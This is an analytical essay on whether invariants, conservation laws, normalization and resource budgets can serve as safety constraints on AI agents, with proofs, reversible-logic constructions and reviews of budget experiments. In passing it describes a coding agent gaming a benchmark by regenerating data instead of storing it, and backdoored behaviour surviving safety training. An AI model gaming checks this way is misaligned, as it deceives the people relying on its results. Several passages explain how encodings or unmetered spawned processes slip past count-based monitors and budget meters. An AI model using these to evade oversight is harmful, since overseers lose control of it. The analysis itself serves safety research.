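# Budgets, conservation laws and normalization as safety constraints on agents

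## Invariants, budgets and normalization: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that chooses a series of actions in some environment, with little or no human direction between them. Some safety proposals fix or cap a quantity within an agent or a group of agents. This quantity might be the number of tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) that the agent may use on a task, the total of the weights it spreads over its inputs, the size of its internal signals, one member's share of influence over a group, or the expected change in the agent's goals. Engineers introduced most of these limits for other reasons, chiefly to control costs or keep neural network training stable, and a limit that does its original job well may do very little for safety. Identifying the limits that improve safety takes some vocabulary from computer science and one simple test.

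### An agent as a state and two rules

In the textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge splits an agent into an internal state and two rules. The update rule takes the current state and the latest observation and returns a new state. The output rule takes the state and returns an action. The agent repeats this cycle of observing, updating and acting.

The state can be tiny. Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, describes a household agent that buys toilet paper and needs to remember little more than a running estimate of the average price. It updates the estimate each day and places a large order if stocks are fairly low and the day's price is under 90% of the estimate. At the other extreme, a modern agent's internal state covers everything it carries from one step to the next or computes on the way to an action: memory, counters, beliefs, goals, and the activations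 (intermediate numbers) of a neural network.

For agents built on language models, *AutoSpec* (2026) counts the conversation history, tool outputs and the state of the environment as the agent's state. The environment is part of the world, though, and it is useful to keep it separate. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use one symbol for the true state of the world, such as a bank balance, and another for the agent's internal picture of it, which the agent builds from its recent observations and actions.

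### Invariants and the two-step proof

A toy agent starts with 10 tokens. Every action uses 1, 2 or 3 tokens, the agent may take an action only if it has enough tokens left, and it stops when it has none. We want to prove that t, the number of tokens left, is always between 0 and 10 inclusive.

At the start t is 10, so the claim holds. Now suppose it holds at some later moment and the agent takes an action of cost k. The payment rule requires k to be no more than t, so t − k is at least 0. Since k is positive, t − k is also smaller than t, and therefore below 10. So the claim still holds after the action, which completes the proof.

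An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and still true after every permitted step. A textbook from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) gives the general result as the Invariant Principle: an invariant is true in every reachable state, meaning every state that some run of the machine can arrive at. The principle is mathematical induction, reworded for machines that move from state to state. The proof does not depend on how the agent picks its actions, so it covers an agent that picks at random and an agent that is trying to cause damage. It does depend on the payment rule, because without it an agent with 1 token left could take an action of cost 3 and end at −2.

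A statement can be true in every reachable state and still fail the two-step proof. Suppose every action lowers the count t by exactly 2, so that t runs 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 and never equals 1. The statement "t is not 1" fails the second step because it allows t = 3, and subtracting 2 from 3 gives 1. The proof works for the stronger statement that t is even, since subtracting 2 from an even number leaves an even number, and 1 is odd. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore use one name for a statement that every step preserves and another for a statement that is true in every reachable state.

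### Conserved quantities, budgets, normalization and projection

A conserved quantity is a number that is computed from the state and that no permitted step changes. In the toy agent, conservation is the equality tokens left + tokens spent = 10. The sum is 10 + 0 at the start, 7 + 3 after the agent spends 3 tokens, and 5 + 5 after it spends 2 more.

A budget is an inequality that sets an upper limit on something the agent uses up. The toy agent may use at most 10 tokens, so after using 3, 2 and 3 it has used 8 and has 2 left. A budget eventually stops the agent, but a conserved quantity need not. For example, an agent can move 10 units among three internal accounts, from (5, 3, 2) to (1, 1, 8) and back, forever.

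Normalization rescales a set of numbers so that their total, or their length as a vector, takes a fixed value. Dividing (2, 1, 1) by its total of 4 gives (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which sums to 1. Normalization preserves only the ratios, so (200, 100, 100) gives the same result. In a small simulation in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) rescales the state vector to length 1 after every step. This is done to compare runs that dissipate energy at different rates fairly, not to restrain the system.

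Projection replaces a state that breaks a constraint with a nearby state that satisfies it. Suppose two weights must sum to 1, but an update leaves them at (0.8, 0.6). Projection subtracts 0.2 from each to give (0.6, 0.4), the closest pair that sums to 1. Normalization also restores the total, but it divides each weight by 1.4 and gives roughly (0.57, 0.43).

When a program uses either kind of repair, the update rule can break the constraint, and the second half of the invariant proof becomes almost trivial because the repaired state satisfies the constraint whatever came before it. However, the constraint holds only after the repair, so it does not cover an action that the agent computes from the unrepaired state.

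### When an invariant proves a safety property

In the narrow technical sense, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the term formally in *Defining Liveness*, building on 1977 work by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Staying within a ten-token budget is a safety property because an agent that has spent an eleventh token cannot unspend it. "The agent eventually answers the question" is not a safety property, because an answer may still come however long the agent has been silent. Alpern and Schneider call a requirement that something good eventually happens a liveness property.

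Proofs of safety properties rest on invariants, but an invariant proves a particular safety property only if the bad event lies outside the permitted states. The toy agent's permitted states exclude spending more than 10 tokens, so the proof above shows that the agent never does so. They don't exclude deleting the user's backups. If deletion costs 1 token, an agent that starts with 10 tokens can delete the backups and have 9 left, which is a permitted state, so the invariant still holds after the backups are gone.

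*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an architecture in which a supervising component ensures that every change of state respects a set of global invariants. The paper equates this with respecting safety properties, but that is true only for the bad events that the invariants exclude, so readers need to check what the invariants are.

A system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties, according to the newsletter Computer Things. This is true when the bad events are things the system itself does, but not when they can happen without it acting. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that causes a crash by refusing to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed.

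### The test: which actions remain possible

An agent affects people outside it through its actions, so a constraint on its internal state is useful to them only to the extent that it rules out actions. Let C be the set of permitted states, o the output rule, and o(C) the set of all actions that o produces from states in C. As long as the constraint holds, the agent's next action lies in o(C), and the constraint guarantees nothing more about that action. If o(C) contains every action, the constraint does not restrict the next action at all.

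Suppose an agent holds two weights, one for sending a message and one for deleting a file, and takes whichever action has the larger weight. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 reduces the possible pairs from a plane to a short line segment. But this doesn't restrict the agent's behaviour, because (0.7, 0.3) leads to sending and (0.3, 0.7) leads to deleting, so o(C) contains both actions. If the weight on sending must also be at least 0.6, o(C) contains only sending.

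When the toy agent has all 10 tokens in its budget, it can take any action, so o(C) is everything and the one-step guarantee rules nothing out. But the budget does limit what the agent can do over a whole run. If deleting a file uses 3 tokens, the agent can delete at most three files, which may or may not be safe depending on the files.

If an agent chooses its actions randomly, o(C) has to include every action with a probability above zero. A language model that samples its next token usually gives every token some probability, unless the sampler cuts off the unlikely ones. The basic test then excludes nothing, so a useful guarantee has to bound the probabilities instead.

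*Embedded Safety-Aligned Intelligence via Differentiable Internal Alignment Embeddings* (2025) proposes a constraint on an agent's internal state rather than its behaviour. The agent has internal vectors that carry forecasts of harm, and the paper derives conditions under which these vectors stay bounded. One condition is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Another limits how strongly repeated updates can amplify a vector. Together they keep the vectors inside a ball of some size, but whether this restricts the agent's actions depends on the output rule. The paper presents the scheme as a conceptual framework and leaves testing to future work.

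Another approach ignores the internal state and works directly on the output. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) assume the worst about o(C) by modeling the AI as a box that may return any action its interface allows. They prove that the software around the box passes on only effects that comply with a written policy. The proof has the usual two parts, one for the initial state and one for each step, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verifies it. They did this for PocketFlow, a minimalist framework for building agents. The method can't enforce rules about truthfulness or deception, because those rules depend on what the AI's words mean.

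### Two gaps

Two gaps limit how much we can infer about harm from a constraint. The first is between internal state and action, and o(C) measures it. The second is between the measured quantity and the real one.

Wooldridge illustrates the measurement gap with an agent whose database contains the sentence "valve 221 is open". The valve may still be shut if a sensor is faulty, the entry is out of date, or the designer meant something else by the sentence. The toilet-paper agent has the same problem with its actions. It can order 12 rolls at $2.10 and not get them, since the shop may have run out or the price may have changed. The proof about the toy agent concerns the number that the meter reports. If one of the agent's actions starts another program whose consumption the meter does not count, the meter still shows at most 10 tokens even though the actual computation exceeded that limit.

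Better proofs do not remove the problem. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, point out that a formal proof shows only that a program meets the requirements as written, in the environment as modelled. They describe a coding agent asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns whatever value a client saved under a given name. The agent raised throughput sixfold and its program passed every correctness test, but the program no longer stored the values. It regenerated them on request, which worked because the benchmark used predictable values. Nobody had written down that the store must keep the data it is given, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they would not have thought of it either. They argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that such gaps are closed, and that the realistic aim is to keep narrowing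 them with evidence from deployment.

Careful proposals state what they assume at this point. Moon and Varshney's theorem requires that all of the agent's external effects pass through the interface they modelled, so the proof would not cover a bug in the operating system beneath it. Pandya and colleagues define failure by outcomes, such as a bank balance below the cost of living, and call an internal state safe if the agent can act from there in a way that avoids failure forever. Their definition therefore concerns the world itself, but it relies on a decoder, which translates the agent's internal state into a state of the world, and it can be no more accurate than that translation.

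### The analogy with physical law

Physical limits bind an agent whatever its goals are, and these constraints are appealing largely because people hope to build software limits that do the same. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the case most strongly in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They imagine hardware that runs only code carrying a proof of its own compliance, and argue that it would rule out forbidden code as firmly as the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion machines. Checking a proof takes little computation, and the result is reliable even if the AI that wrote the proof is not.

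Moon and Varshney draw on engineering instead. A reactor's control rods drop under gravity when active control fails, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure regardless of what raised it. Both work without anyone diagnosing the fault, which is an advantage for AI because the alternatives depend on facts about the model that nobody can yet verify. They cite experiments in which planted bad behaviour survived safety training, and others in which a model's written reasoning did not match the computation behind its answer. Engineers can prove an invariant of the surrounding software without determining the model's goals.

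Fagan takes the analogy literally and bases a notion of safety on conserved physical quantities, independent of an agent's architecture or programming. It includes limits on how fast a system does work on its surroundings and how fast it irreversibly processes information. These limits define the region in which intelligent systems can remain stable, and Fagan does not propose them as rules for software to enforce. Fagan concedes that the harder cases are highly capable systems that stay stable indefinitely.

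The analogy with physics is weaker than it looks in two ways. A law of physics holds without upkeep, but a software invariant holds only while some mechanism enforces it, and mechanisms fail. Physical laws also permit a great deal of harm. Energy is conserved in every explosion, and the o(C) test applied to conservation of energy returns every action that anyone has ever taken. A relief valve protects a boiler because an engineer chose to limit pressure, which is what bursts boilers. Few of the quantities that people propose to fix inside an AI agent are so directly linked to the damage.

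A conservation rule can also forbid too much. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that strict conservation in a language model's reasoning would exclude even harmless novelty, and shows that containment does not require it. If all the premises come from an authorized body of knowledge, and each reasoning step only draws out what those premises support, the answer stays within bounds even though it contains something new. Other conservation rules forbid too little, since a machine can keep a quantity exactly constant and still carry out any computation.

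## What a system can still compute when a quantity is conserved

In *Conservative Logic*, Fredkin and Toffoli (1982) designed a computer in which signals can move but never appear or disappear. They built this simplified conservation of energy into its logic to show that a computer could in principle run without giving off heat. The machine can still compute everything an ordinary computer can, and this is the strongest general argument against conservation laws as a safety measure.

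### The Fredkin gate

The basic part is a gate with one control wire and two data wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. If the control is 1, the gate swaps the two data values, and if the control is 0, it leaves them alone. This section follows the convention in *The Classification of Reversible Bit Operations* (Aaronson, Grier and Schaeffer, 2015). The 1982 paper uses the opposite convention, with a swap when the control is 0.

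Swapping two values can't change the number of 1s, so a circuit of Fredkin gates conserves that number, whatever the circuit's size or wiring.

To compute AND, put x on the control wire, y on one data wire and a constant 0 on the other:

| Input (x, y, 0) | Output (x, (not x) and y, x and y) | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
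| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |

The last output wire carries a 1 only when x and y are both 1, which is AND. The same gate computes NOT if the data wires start as 0 and 1. They stay as 0 and 1 when x is 0 and become 1 and 0 when x is 1, so the first carries a copy of x and the second carries its opposite. AND, NOT and copying are enough to build any Boolean function, meaning any rule that turns a fixed number of input bits into output bits. A circuit can therefore compute any such function while keeping its number of 1s constant, provided somebody supplies the fixed 0s and 1s that its gates need as inputs.

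### The price: constants and leftover bits

Computing AND with a Fredkin gate requires a constant 0 as an input and produces two extra outputs, which Fredkin and Toffoli call garbage. Some garbage is unavoidable because the gate's outputs must always determine its inputs, and an AND result of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. If an engineer converts an ordinary circuit one gate at a time, the number of constants and the amount of garbage grow in proportion to the number of gates.

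An engineer can avoid most of this overhead by running the circuit forwards, copying the answer, and then running the circuit backwards. The backward run turns the garbage back into the original constants, leaving only the input and the copied answer. Fredkin and Toffoli picture the memory as a magnetic board with tokens that the computation can slide around but never add or remove.

*Reversible Logic Synthesis with Minimal Usage of Ancilla Bits* (Xu, 2015) shows that Fredkin gates and a single constant bit, which returns to its starting value at the end, can build every reversible transformation that preserves the number of 1s. The best earlier construction needed five constant bits. With none, the task is impossible, even with an unlimited supply of spare bits whose values are unknown. For instance, Fredkin gates alone can't build a gate that swaps two wires only when two separate controls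 are both 1.

So limiting the supply of constants does little to help a designer who hopes conservation will make dangerous computations require too many resources, because it is hard to withhold one known bit from a system that has any working memory.

### A code that makes the count uninformative

The copying step above produces a pair of wires that carry 01 if the answer is 0 and 10 if the answer is 1. If a system stores all its information this way, every pair contains one 1, so the encoded form of any n-bit message contains exactly n ones. For example, the four-bit message 0011 becomes 01011010, and 1100 becomes 10100101. If 0011 means "send the report" and 1100 means "delete the backups", a monitor that only counts 1s gets 4 for both.

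In this code, swapping the two wires of a pair flips the bit. One Fredkin gate flips y only when x is 1, using a wire of x as the control and the two wires of y as the data. Two Fredkin gates on the wires act as one Fredkin gate on the coded bits. Aaronson and colleagues show that these operations together generate every reversible transformation of the coded message, without leaving garbage bits.

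For any agent with n bits of memory, however dangerous, we can build a second agent that stores the same memory on 2n wires in the two-wire code. Its update rule makes the same changes to the encoded memory, and its output rule decodes the memory before choosing an action, so the two agents behave identically in every situation. The second agent also obeys a conservation law, because its encoded memory always has exactly n ones. By the o(C) test, this law rules out no actions.

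The same argument works for quantities other than bits. In the earlier example of three accounts that always total 10, two accounts can carry any message whose values add up to no more than 10, and the third can hold the remainder. A parallel result, discussed under fixed attention totals, holds for networks with bounded sensitivity.

Conserving the number of 1s reduces storage capacity only slightly. Sixteen wires have 65,536 possible states, and 12,870 of these have exactly eight 1s, so the capacity falls by about 2.35 bits out of 16. The two-wire code uses only 256 of those 12,870 states, and a better code could fit 13-bit messages into the same wires. The loss grows very slowly with the number of wires, reaching only about 5.3 bits for 1,000 wires with exactly 500 ones.

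These figures are for the least restrictive case, in which half the wires carry a 1. If exactly one of the same 16 wires must carry a 1, only 16 states remain, and if none may carry a 1, only one state remains. A conservation law can therefore be very restrictive at some values of the conserved quantity, but the restriction there comes from the small number of states.

### The same result for a moving ball

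The conserved quantity can also be a number of physical objects. Fredkin and Toffoli described a computer made of identical balls that bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors. A ball at a given place and time stands for a 1, and an empty place stands for a 0. The number of balls never changes, and with the right mirrors and starting positions the balls can carry out any computation.

*Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) shows that a single ball can carry out the computation of any Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer, with an unlimited tape for memory). The ball moves at constant speed on a flat table constructed for that machine and rebounds from fixed walls. Earlier constructions used many balls, three-dimensional walls, or moving walls.

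The ball's speed is constant, but this doesn't limit the computation, because the information is stored in the ball's position. Miranda and Ramos encode the whole tape as a point on a line segment, which has infinitely many points. The construction is an idealization because it needs exact positions and walls with infinitely many tiny wiggles, and no physical table could have either. But it shows that a system can be unpredictable even when a conserved quantity is known exactly, since no algorithm can decide in general whether such a ball will ever repeat its path.

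### Every quantity that reversible gates can conserve

A designer could reply that counting 1s was a poor choice and that some other conserved quantity would do better. For reversible gates on bits, Aaronson and colleagues settle the matter with a complete classification. They assume that rearranging wires is free, and that constants are available as long as they return to their starting values. Leaving aside gates that only rearrange or flip individual bits, and some complications among the affine gates described below, reversible gates can conserve only the following:

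- the number of 1s;
- the remainder when the number of 1s is divided by some fixed number k (with k = 2, a gate may turn three 1s into five but not into four);
- for any two possible inputs, whether the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd or even.

How much a set of gates can compute depends mainly on whether the gates are affine. A gate is affine if each output depends only on whether the number of 1s among some fixed subset of the inputs is odd or even. For example, the gate that flips y when x is 1 is affine, because the new y is 1 when exactly one of x and the old y is 1. AND is not affine, because it outputs 1 for exactly one of the four possible inputs, while an affine function of two bits outputs 1 for none, two or all of them.

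The theorem on computing power allows coded inputs. One string of bits stands for 0 and another for 1, as in the two-wire code, and the gates must transform the strings as the desired operation would transform the bits. Aaronson and colleagues prove that any set of gates with at least one non-affine member can carry out every reversible transformation on suitably coded inputs. An affine set can carry out every affine transformation, unless all its gates merely rearrange or flip bits. Any gate that conserves the number of 1s and does more than rearrange its wires can be used to build the Fredkin gate, so it can also carry out every reversible transformation on coded inputs.

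A system that conserves the number of 1s, or the remainder when that number is divided by a fixed number, can still compute any function. Conserving whether the overlap between two inputs is odd or even does limit computation, because every gate that conserves it is affine and can't compute AND. This property is also awkward to monitor, because it compares two possible runs and so can't be confirmed by measuring only one.

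Real agents aren't reversible, because ordinary software erases information all the time. This doesn't make conservation laws any better as safety constraints, since allowing irreversible steps as well can only add to what a system can compute. The two-wire agent described earlier also works with any update rule, reversible or not.

### What does limit behaviour

The argument depends on the system having room for the coded message, operations rich enough to work on it, and an output rule that reads it. Removing any of these does restrict what the system can compute.

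A system's room for computation depends on how many states it can distinguish. An agent with k bits of memory has 2^k states, so it can separate at most 2^k histories. If two histories leave it in the same state, it will respond to the same future in the same way, or with the same probabilities if it acts at random. An agent with 3 bits of memory and no outside help can't keep a tally from 0 to 8, however it encodes the count, because that takes nine states and it has eight.

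In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for language models with a fixed-size memory, such as the state space model Mamba. They consider tasks, such as adding long numbers, in which the number of likely answers grows without limit as the problems get harder. Two four-digit numbers can have 17,999 different sums, but a model with 10 bits of memory that always answers the same way from the same state can produce at most 1,024 of them. Past some level of difficulty, every model with a fixed-size memory fails on a substantial share of problems. Writing out its reasoning first doesn't help the model, because anything it writes has to pass back through the same small memory.

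The limit disappears once the model can read and write an outside store any number of times, though a single tool call is not enough. Malach and colleagues prove that, with suitable training data, a fixed-memory model with this access can learn any computable task of this kind and handle problems of any length. They trained Mamba to add numbers of up to five digits using a tool that moved a pointer along the text and read one token at a time, and it then added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A memory cap therefore constrains an agent only as far as its access to files, notes and messages is also controlled, and many agents need that access to do their jobs.

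Even a memory cap with no leaks is weak protection in practice. A network with a million bits of state can distinguish 2^1,000,000 histories, far more than any agent will encounter. A tiny memory limits how complicated the agent's behaviour can be, but the behaviour can still be harmful, since an agent with one bit of memory can delete a database if deleting it takes one command.

Allowing a system only weak operations restricts it more firmly. A purely affine system can't compute AND, so it can't follow a plan such as "copy the files if the password works and nobody is logged in". For the same reason, it can't follow a safety rule such as "delete only if the owner and the administrator have both agreed". The restriction is also fragile. Aaronson and colleagues note that the gate that flips y when x is 1, together with any non-affine gate, generates every reversible transformation, so one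 overlooked non-affine component would be enough to restore full power.

A conservation law can be useful when the output rule depends on the conserved quantity. If an agent's action depends only on the number of 1s in its memory, and that number is always eight, the agent always takes the same action, whatever it computes internally. This guarantee is complete, but the agent is useless. A more practical rule lets the conserved quantity set the size of the action and leaves the choice of action free. The billiard ball can compute anything, but it always hits the wall at the same speed, so a wall that can withstand one head-on impact at that speed is safe whatever the ball computes, unless repeated impacts wear it down. As with the relief valve, this works because the damage depends on the quantity that the rule controls.

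### Would training find the code?

The theorems show that a constrained system can compute anything, but they don't establish how likely a given training process is to produce a system that does. Clever people designed Fredkin gates and two-wire codes, and a neural network might never find anything like them.

But an agent that performs well on varied tasks under a conservation law must already represent information in a way the law doesn't disturb, because otherwise it couldn't do the tasks. It can learn to do this without trying to evade anything. The reply could still hold for a dangerous computation that ordinary work never requires, but then the safety comes from what the agent happened not to learn, and the conservation law adds little.

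Counting gates also suggests that full computing power is common. Of the 40,320 reversible gates on three bits, Aaronson and colleagues find that 37,980 can generate every reversible transformation. Only 36 of the 40,320 conserve the number of 1s. Of those, 30 can generate every transformation that conserves it, and the other six only rearrange the wires. Among larger gates that conserve the number of 1s, one drawn at random almost always generates all the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because training doesn't draw gates at random.

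*MC-LSTM* (2021) describes a trained recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its memory cells hold a conserved "mass" that can enter, leave or move between cells, but the network can't create or destroy it. How the mass moves depends on what the cells contain, so its distribution across the cells can carry information from one step to the next even when the total stays fixed.

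The best evidence at scale comes from the normalized transformer, which *nGPT* (2024) introduced to make training faster and more stable. Every hidden vector and every vector in its weight matrices has length 1. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, trained versions with up to 30 billion parameters. The largest needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalized model of the same architecture to predict unseen text equally well. They also changed the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule, so the gain isn't due to normalization alone, but the constraint didn't stop training from finding a capable model. This is unsurprising, because fixing the length of one of the largest model's hidden vectors removes only one of its 2,048 degrees of freedom.

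In one place, keeping every vector at length 1 would have limited the model too much. A language model scores each possible next token, and the constraint keeps these scores between −1 and 1. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the model could then never give any token a probability above 0.01%. The normalized transformer therefore multiplies each score by an adjustable number that the constraint doesn't cover. Loshchilov and Ginsburg found that in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, the average multiplier kept growing until training ended, except during a brief initial phase.

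## Caps on tokens, money and other resources

A budget, unlike a conserved total, eventually stops the agent, so budgets are useful for controlling costs. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed until the $47,000 bill arrived. Almost any cap would have stopped that loop early. It is less clear whether the same cap would prevent much harm, because that depends on how closely the price of an action matches the damage it can do.

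### A hard budget, step by step

The toy agent with 10 tokens had a hard budget, meaning one that no run can exceed. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, build the same thing into agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. At each step the program does the following:

1. It includes the remaining budget, b, in the state that the agent sees.
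2. It works out the cost of each available action and blocks every action that costs more than b.
3. It lets the agent choose among the actions that are left.
4. It subtracts the cost of the chosen action from b.

The two-step proof for the toy agent applies here too, so b never goes negative. If there are several budgets, such as money and time, the program blocks any action that would exceed even one of them.

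The proof would work even if the agent couldn't see b. But the best action often depends on b, since an agent with one dose of a drug left should act differently from an agent with ten. Including b in the state also summarizes everything that matters about past spending in one number, so standard training methods still apply.

Mguni and colleagues assume that doing nothing is always possible and uses none of the budget. Without this assumption, an agent with b = 0 could have every action blocked. The assumption suits a program that answers questions, which can stop at any time, but not a drone, which uses its battery even to hover. Stopping can also be dangerous, as with the agent that refused to steer a car approaching an obstacle.

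In one of Mguni and colleagues' tests, the agent chooses between fast-acting and long-acting insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A budget on interventions doesn't prevent dangerously low blood sugar, because one badly timed dose can cause it. They therefore treat that risk separately, with an optional shield that simulates a few steps ahead and rejects an action if the simulated patient enters a forbidden range. Their agent kept blood sugar in the target range 90.9% of the time and never let it fall below that range, but the budget proof covers only how much of its budget the agent uses.

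### Limits that hold only on average

Many methods for learning under a cost limit give a weaker guarantee, since they limit only the average total cost over all the runs that a policy could produce. They model an agent acting in a partly random environment as a constrained Markov decision process, and look for the policy with the highest average reward among those that meet this limit.

Suppose the limit on average use is 10 units, and a policy uses 0 units in half its runs and 20 in the other half. Its average is 10, so it satisfies the limit, although half its runs use twice that amount. A policy that uses 0 units in 99 runs out of 100 and 1,000 in the remaining run also satisfies the limit. A hard budget of 10 units per run rules out both policies.

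The usual definition also discounts later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a cost of 100 that arrives after 50 steps counts as about 0.5. This may suit a financial model, but it's a strange way to count damage, because late damage can be just as bad as early damage.

Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, show that tracking the remaining budget and blocking actions whose expected future resource use exceeds it gives the average guarantee if the environment and the policy are deterministic, but can fail if they are random. For example, suppose an agent has a budget of 10 units, with no discounting, and considers an action that uses 2. The least it can use afterwards is either 4 or 12 units, with equal probability. The expected total is 2 + 8 = 10, so the program permits the action. If the minimum turns out to be 12, the agent has no way to continue within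 the 8 units it has left.

Brahmanage and Kumar fix this by changing what the agent tracks. In the example, their rule resets the budget to 4 after good luck and to 12 after bad luck. The agent can always continue, and its total cost is 6 or 14, which averages 10. But the tracked number is no longer the amount left, and half the runs go over 10. Mguni and colleagues avoid the problem because doing nothing has a cost of 0 in their model, so the minimum cost of continuing is always 0.

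An agent's average cost can be under a limit even when some of its individual costs are over it. Brahmanage and Kumar scale costs so that the limit is 1. On one task, where a simulated robot has to press buttons, their method had an average cost of 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10, and they count it as safe. If every measured cost had been between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could have been at most about 0.41, so some of the costs were well over the limit.

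Limiting the average cost over thousands of runs is the right way to control a company's monthly bill, but an average limit on irreversible damage still permits such damage if it is rare enough.

### Delegation

Agents built on language models often hand parts of a job to other agents, and capping each agent separately doesn't cap the total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the total for a whole tree of agents. Under its rule, a parent's own use plus the budgets it gives its children may not exceed the parent's budget.

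The proof is by induction from the bottom of the tree. If an agent has no children, its tracker keeps its own use, which is the only use to count, within its budget. For an agent with children, suppose that each child and its descendants together stay within the child's budget. Then the total for the parent and its descendants is at most the parent's own use plus its children's budgets, and the rule keeps that sum within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up the tree shows that total use is no more than the top agent's budget.

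For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens might use 20,000 itself and give its two children 50,000 and 30,000. The first child can pass on some of its 50,000, but the whole tree still can't use more than 100,000.

The rule has to count the parent's own use as well as the budgets it gives its children. If it only compared the children's budgets with the parent's, an agent with a budget of 100 tokens could use all 100 and also give a child a budget of 100. The child could do the same, and a chain of five agents could use 500 tokens. Talluri and colleagues state this weaker rule in a diagram, but their appendix shows that the induction fails with it and adds the parent's own use.

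They apply the rule to six quantities at once. The diagram gives these budgets for an orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work, and its three children:

| | Iterations | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
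| Tester | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Left for the orchestrator's own use | 0 | 0 | 340,000 | 90 | 0 | 1 |

The last row follows from the full rule, under which this orchestrator is not allowed to run any iterations or make any tool calls itself, though the children's budgets satisfy the weaker rule.

The theorem explicitly assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost, every search of the code ends within a fixed depth, and an agent has finitely many actions to choose from at each step. The proof also requires that the tracker never let an agent's recorded use exceed its budget.

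The weakest assumption is that resource use is fixed, because a language model that samples its words can give a short or a long answer to the same prompt. Talluri and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee then covers only expected use. They add a formula that bounds the probability of large overruns, and they describe the chance of using twice the budget as vanishing for the budgets in their tests. With their figures of 50 steps and at most 6,000 tokens per step, the formula puts that chance below about 1 in 67,000 for a budget of 100,000 tokens. For their smallest preset budget, 10,000 tokens, the bound is 89%, which guarantees very little. Using that preset's own limit of 5 steps lowers the bound to 33%.

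Their scheme lets a program check the budgets before the first model call and reject a plan whose budgets don't add up. What a parent will later spend isn't known at that point, so the plan has to set aside an amount for it.

Children that run at the same time can together exceed their parent's budget. If a parent has 10 units left and opens three children at once, each capped at whatever the parent has left, they can use 30 units between them. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) therefore require the system to reserve each child's budget atomically (in a single step that nothing can interrupt), so that two children can't claim the same units. Retries would also multiply the budget if each attempt got a fresh allowance, so in Talluri and colleagues' system a failed task draws on the same pool when it runs again.

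### What the Agent Contracts experiments measured

Ye and Tan give each agent a contract that specifies its task, tools, resource and time limits, and conditions for success and for stopping. To enforce the contract, they include the agent's usage so far in its prompts, hoping it will economize. An external monitor also adds up actual use after each action and halts the agent when it reaches a limit.

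The main experiment used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and another tested it, then either approved it or asked for changes. The pair tried each problem once with a contract and once without.

| | Without contract | With contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Limit on rounds of revision | 6 | 3 |
| Average tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
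| Variance of token use | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Average model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Average token use fell by 90% and its variance fell by a factor of 525, so the contract eliminated the runs with very high token use. But the 50,000-token cap can't have stopped those runs. If even one of the 70 runs under contract had reached 50,000 tokens, the variance would have been at least 30 million, about three times the reported figure.

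The saving must have come from the other two differences, the limit on rounds and the prompts about resource use. Halving the number of model calls accounts for only a factor of two. Tokens per call also fell, from about 3,845 to about 769. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents wrote shorter answers because of the prompts or had less earlier conversation to reread because they stopped sooner.

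Of 70 problems, the agents solved 42 without the contract and 37 with it. The p-value was 0.13, so a difference at least this large would appear about 13% of the time if the contract had no effect. That's weak evidence of a loss, but the sample is too small to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

A second experiment tested delegation. In 50 trials, an orchestrator divided a budget among a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, and the combined allocations never exceeded the total. We should expect this, because the program blocks any allocation larger than the budget it has left. In one of these trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it.

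### Overruns within a single call

Both results can be true because one concerns the budgets and the other concerns actual use. The allocation rule keeps the sum of the budgets within the total. Ye and Tan explain that the monitor receives the figure for actual use only after each model call has finished.

Suppose an agent has a budget of B tokens and a single call can use at most m. The monitor lets a call start only while the agent has used fewer than B tokens, so the agent's final use is below B + m. In the trial above, if the monitor checked after every call, the last call must have used more than 16,000 tokens.

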